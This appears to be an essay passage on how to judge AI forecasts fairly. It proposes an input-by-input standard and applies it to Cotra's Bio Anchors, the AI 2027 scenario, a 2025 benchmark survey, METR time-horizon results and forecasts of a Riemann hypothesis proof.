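The degrees of surprise are easy to apply to forecasts about AI, which often include probabilities. Cotra's model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, so its arrival by then would be a significant but not perfect surprise to someone who relied on the model. It would hardly surprise Kokotajlo, who recalls getting a median of about 2030 from Cotra's spreadsheet.

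It also helps to judge the forecaster separately from the people who used the forecast. Cotra could be at fault for an input, Open Philanthropy could be at fault for ignoring her warnings about it, and either could be true without the other. Even if a funder reasonably discounted Yudkowsky's objections because of his earlier misses, as Western governments discounted Georgia's, his argument could still have been sound.

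Deception matters less in AI forecasting than company secrecy, which can hide a result without anyone trying to mislead a forecaster. The term "discontinuity" needs care, because faster-than-expected progress may continue a trend that the forecaster measured badly.

The framework's main weakness is that it doesn't explain how to weigh these considerations. Nearly every forecast is difficult and made under time pressure, so a sympathetic reviewer can almost always find an excuse, while a hostile one can just as easily find a criterion the forecaster failed.

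### A standard for a single input

A stricter approach is to judge one input at a time, with four questions:

- Was evidence about the input accessible to the forecaster at the time?
- Was checking that evidence affordable, given the size of the project?
- Did the input make much difference to the result?
- Did the stated range reflect how little the forecaster admitted to knowing?

If the evidence about an input was accessible, practical to check and important to the result, a competent forecaster should have checked it. Otherwise the forecaster could reasonably leave the input unchecked, but still had to give it a wide enough range. Limited time can excuse a rough estimate but not a narrow range around it, because widening a range takes minutes.

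A reviewer can test how much an input matters by moving it across its plausible range and seeing how far the result shifts. The earlier hand calculation puts the medium-horizon anchor of Bio Anchors within reach in 2044. Dividing the required computation by ten brings that date forward by less than three years. Raising algorithmic progress from a factor of 1.3 a year to 1.9, the fastest figure in the evidence Cotra used, brings it forward by about six years.

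The model multiplies the growth rates for spending, prices and algorithms together, so raising any one of them by a tenth has the same effect on the date. The rate most worth checking is therefore the one with the widest plausible range, provided that checking could narrow it.

Whoever answers the four questions should ideally not know the outcome. The question of whether a check was practical is especially vulnerable to hindsight, since it is easy to decide that a forecaster had time for the one check that would have helped.

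### Whether to blame Cotra for the algorithmic input

The first argument for blaming Cotra is that finding the problem would have taken little work. Her main source, the paper on image classifiers, also contained the faster results for translation and Go, which she could have taken into account within hours. She knew of only one other paper that measured algorithmic progress systematically, and Astral Codex Ten quotes her as saying she had not done a systematic literature review. Repeating the image-classifier exercise on language models would have taken longer, but it would have been reasonable for a report of this size.

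Cotra used a fixed halving time for each anchor, and this input mattered a great deal, although she wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

In her defence, Cotra was open about the weakness and gave readers tools for changing the inputs, which Alexander regards as a sensitivity analysis "at least in spirit". She also had a good reason to work mainly on the computation required. Estimates of it spanned 22 orders of magnitude, and at two and a half to three years for each, that range moves the date by nearly 60 years. The halving times in her evidence, from 13 to 36 months, move it by only seven years, from 2038 to 2045.

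Those seven years also show that an honest range might not have been enough. With the threefold yearly progress that Epoch AI later estimated, the hand calculation gives about 2035, outside the range. To include that date, Cotra would have had to give some weight to the thin evidence from translation and Go. Two years later, even Hobbhahn's fastest estimate was only a doubling every year.

Cotra's central estimate was therefore mostly sound work, though it proved wrong. She could have defended 1.7 more easily than 1.3, but neither was close to 3. Using a fixed value for an input she had barely researched was an error she had enough information to avoid.

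That error probably had a modest practical effect. A fair range would have made an early arrival look more likely without moving the median to the 2030s. A reviewer can fairly criticise Cotra for making the early dates look too unlikely, but would find it much harder to argue that she should have predicted them.

### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest survey, in which Cotra came third out of 421, is a useful test of ordinary competence because its respondents were forecasting only a year ahead and had recent scores to start from. They were also open to the idea of fast progress, and according to Epoch AI, half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Those with short timelines did about as well as those with longer ones, so general beliefs about the speed of progress didn't help much.

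The median forecast was very close on FrontierMath but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, the cybersecurity test. The Cybench score was 35% when people made their forecasts. Respondents expected the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks to triple, but it rose more than eightfold.

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. Some judged the Cybench tasks to be hard instead of extrapolating from the published scores. That error looks avoidable, since drawing a trend line takes minutes. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, which was a reasonable guess that turned out to be wrong. A reviewer would have to read each person's reasons to tell which kind of error they had made.

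SWE-Bench Verified, the test of fixing software problems, is the opposite case. The median forecast was too high. Some respondents had pointed out that companies were working hard on this benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly once they leave the bottom of the scale. Epoch AI still considers these arguments broadly right and suggests that the lower score might have been due to chance. If so, respondents who used those arguments reasoned soundly and would be wrong to abandon the method because of one result.

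The clearest mistake in the survey was on RE-Bench, the machine learning test, even though the median forecast there was very good. Some respondents predicted an average score above about 1.82, the maximum implied by the survey's background information. They may have had a reason to reject the limit, but Epoch AI suspects from their explanations that they hadn't considered it. A reviewer could have caught this kind of error on the day the forecast arrived, without knowing the outcome.

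### A forecast that ran too fast

Most of the misses so far came from expecting too little, which makes it tempting to treat boldness as competence. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, made the opposite sort of error, at least at first. Their scenario, published in April 2025, described how AI might advance until it automated all coding and then became superintelligent in the course of 2027. (Scott Alexander, one of its writers, also wrote the Astral Codex Ten review of Bio Anchors.)

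In early 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its own scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the scenario's 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would take 32 months, and the events of its final year would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029.

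The 65% is an average of very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Counting each prediction equally instead of averaging by category raises the figure to 75%, but AI Futures Project preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computation.

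Critics had questioned fast timelines before the grading. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, had argued publicly for timelines of several decades, partly because he puts less trust in benchmarks as a guide to timelines. His objection is reasoned but doesn't include a figure for 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a LessWrong post by ryan_greenblatt (2025), is easier to check. It noted in August 2025 that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, with AI completing eight-hour software tasks by August, but that progress had been only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

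The August post supports the later grading, but it can't show that the scenario was careless in April, because the post relied on four more months of data. It is better evidence about when the forecasters should have changed their minds, and they did lengthen their timelines during 2025.

The reasons for the shortfall lead to different verdicts. One graph the authors had shared showed the wrong line for their model. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected line from the same model. The error was avoidable, since checking a graph against the model behind it takes little effort. But it was an error in presentation, and the underlying forecast was nearly right.

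The scenario also overstated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025. A controlled trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use the AI tools of that period. The results were not available in April, so the authors deserve less blame for this error.

The authors should also have expected a pace below 100%. They had chosen 2027 as the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but their medians were somewhat later because progress could run late by much more than it could run early. They therefore thought progress was more likely to fall behind the scenario than to keep up with it. Someone who treats the 65% as a refutation is judging one possible scenario as though it were a median forecast.

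### How the verdict on AI 2027 changed

The February verdict lasted less than a year. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had already shortened their timelines in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. In August, they changed their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and felt "somewhat more confident" because they had better methods and more evidence.

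In November METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed relative to March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which put reality five months ahead of AI 2027. Three months earlier, even using their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%.

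The February grading still holds for 2025, which it found had been slower than the scenario. It would be a mistake to treat either that result or the November figure as a lasting judgement on the forecasters. If progress sped up by a factor of 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation (1.3^0.8) gives only 1.2, and progress could easily fall behind the scenario again.

Other researchers can't do much to narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. It would be harsh to blame Lifland and colleagues for their August forecast, since they couldn't have seen what METR saw inside the company. They had described their original method as having "huge weaknesses", so they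 could have allowed more for an unpleasant surprise, but an outcome that a forecaster gives a 4% chance should still happen one time in 25.

The verdict also depends on what the reviewer measures:

| When | What the reviewer compared with AI 2027 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Measurable predictions for 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace |
| 10 November 2026 | How much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic | Five months ahead |
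| 21 November 2026 | Length of real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI and Google | Less than 1% of the scenario's figure |

The last row comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which used company data on how staff work with AI. At 80% reliability, the task lengths in the scenario were 111 times those at OpenAI and 114 times those at Google. This isn't quite a fair test of the forecast, because the scenario's figures were for METR's tidy coding tasks and office work is messier. But the gap is a good reason not to treat the coding figures as a measure of how much work AI can take over.

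METR's other report that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A reviewer who cares about coding and one who cares about research judgement could reasonably disagree about whether AI 2027 is running early or late.

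### Whether anyone should have foreseen the Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step by computer within a day. Days earlier, the central estimate on Metaculus had been 2035. According to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month before that.

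Forecasters had some public evidence. In August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. On 6 October, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem, including one on a weaker version of the hypothesis. Other evidence was private. Alpöge used a model that Anthropic had not released, and the final advance took about six weeks.

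Metaculus forecasters were responding, since their date had already moved from the 2040s in July to 2035. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the date they actually believed was probably somewhat earlier. Still, 2035 looks hard to defend after 6 October. If those 722 results justified even tripling the yearly chance of a proof, the median wait should have fallen from eight and a half years to under three, which would put the date at about 2029.

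Even then, a proof in November 2026 would have looked very unlikely. If the yearly chance of a proof is constant, the probability of one in any given 40 days is about 0.9% with a median of 2035 and about 2.7% with a median of 2029. A competent outsider should have expected a proof much sooner than 2035, but couldn't reasonably have expected one that month.

Claude did worse than Metaculus. When asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it gave 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. A steady 0.05% every 40 days implies a median wait of about 150 years, and even 0.5% implies 15 years. This quick calculation would have shown that Claude's figure was inconsistent with the public Metaculus forecast. If that forecast is taken as 0.9% for the same window, Metaculus scored about four bits better than Claude. Claude later recognised that its worst mistake was to ignore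 the possibility that somebody was asking because the proof already existed.

Some people responded to the proof by saying the problem must have been easier than everyone thought. If so, forecasters misjudged the problem more than they misjudged AI. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, accepted the point but replied that finding much more efficient AI algorithms might also be easier than expected.

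Forecasters can also overcorrect after a miss like this. Traders in one prediction market raised their estimate of the chance that someone would settle another famous problem, P versus NP, before 2028 from 5% to over 50% within about a week. P versus NP asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low and over 50% was an overreaction.

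### What forecasters said about their own misses

Several forecasters reviewed their own records in 2026, and the most useful reviews identify the particular belief that failed. For example, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had expected AI to manage software tasks about four times as long as METR's when the results were easy to check. The actual multiple seemed to be about 20. Anyone whose forecast used the old figure can replace it and see what changes.

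Tom Davidson, whose model extended Bio Anchors, similarly divided his mistake into parts in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He had greatly underestimated how much useful research labour a better model would provide. He changed his mind only a little about the argument that a shortage of computation would slow research, because progress at twice the old speed ruled out only the strongest version of it.

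In March 2025, Todd projected what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued, and by October his figures were already too low. He also found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. When they predicted something would happen in six months, it would have been fairly accurate to assume it would take six to 18 months. That rule is useful for the period he checked, but he worked it out after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new predictions.

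### One 2026 forecast judged in full

In January 2026 Cotra also predicted that by the end of the year, the longest software task an AI model could complete half the time on METR's tests would take a person 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. By 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she thought these figures were much too conservative and guessed that the task length would be over 100 hours.

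When she made the forecast, the best model could handle tasks of about five hours. ryan_greenblatt's August 2025 post had given three doubling times, so we can easily calculate what each implied for a year later.

| Period of the trend | Doubling time | Task length after a year, starting from five hours |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 210 days | 17 hours |
| 2024 | 185 days | 20 hours |
| First part of 2025 | 135 days | 33 hours |

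Cotra started from the long-run trend, then raised her estimate to 24 hours because recent progress might be faster. Her range includes all three results in the table. Her median implies a doubling about every five months, close to the five and a half months that Kokotajlo and Lifland were using at the time, so well-informed people working separately had reached a similar figure.

On 29 January, METR published a revised set of tests that suggested faster growth. Kokotajlo then cut his estimate of the doubling time to four months, and Lifland cut his to four and a half. The revised tests came out two weeks after Cotra's forecast, so they can't count against it.

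The January forecast was competent by the standard set out above. Cotra used the accessible evidence, which took little effort to check. She identified the doubling time as the most important input and gave a range wide enough to cover the main disagreement about it.

A new model, Claude Opus 4.6, changed her mind. METR estimated in February that it could handle tasks of about 12 hours, and it solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. But METR's tests had so few long tasks left that the 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To reach 100 hours by December, the length of task AI could handle would have had to double about every 3.3 months starting from 12 hours, or about every 2.4 months starting from 5.3 hours.

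In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set with checkable answers. If a lognormal curve fits Cotra's January percentiles, 27 hours is at about the 58th percentile, so the result wasn't a miss. A result of 100 hours would have been at about the 99th.

The new tests may not be comparable with the old ones. An increase from 12 hours in February to 27 in November implies a doubling time of nearly eight months, but Kinniment and colleagues report 3.6 months. Either the February estimate was too high or the new tests give lower figures for the same ability. The best models might well score far above 27 hours on the old tests, if those tests could still measure them.

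The type of task also matters. Cotra thought in March that AI could already complete some very precisely specified projects that would take a person more than 100 hours, and Redwood Research's twentyfold gap is consistent with that. But her 100-hour guess was about METR's ordinary mix of tasks, which are less precisely specified. She also suspected that the measure might stop making sense at that length, because people usually divide a months-long project into smaller jobs.

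With a few weeks of 2026 left, the January forecast looks well made and accurate on METR's current tests. Cotra was right to raise her estimate in March, but she gave no range for the new figure, even though it relied on a measurement with a very wide one. The January forecast, which she thought was a mistake, is easier to defend than the March one.
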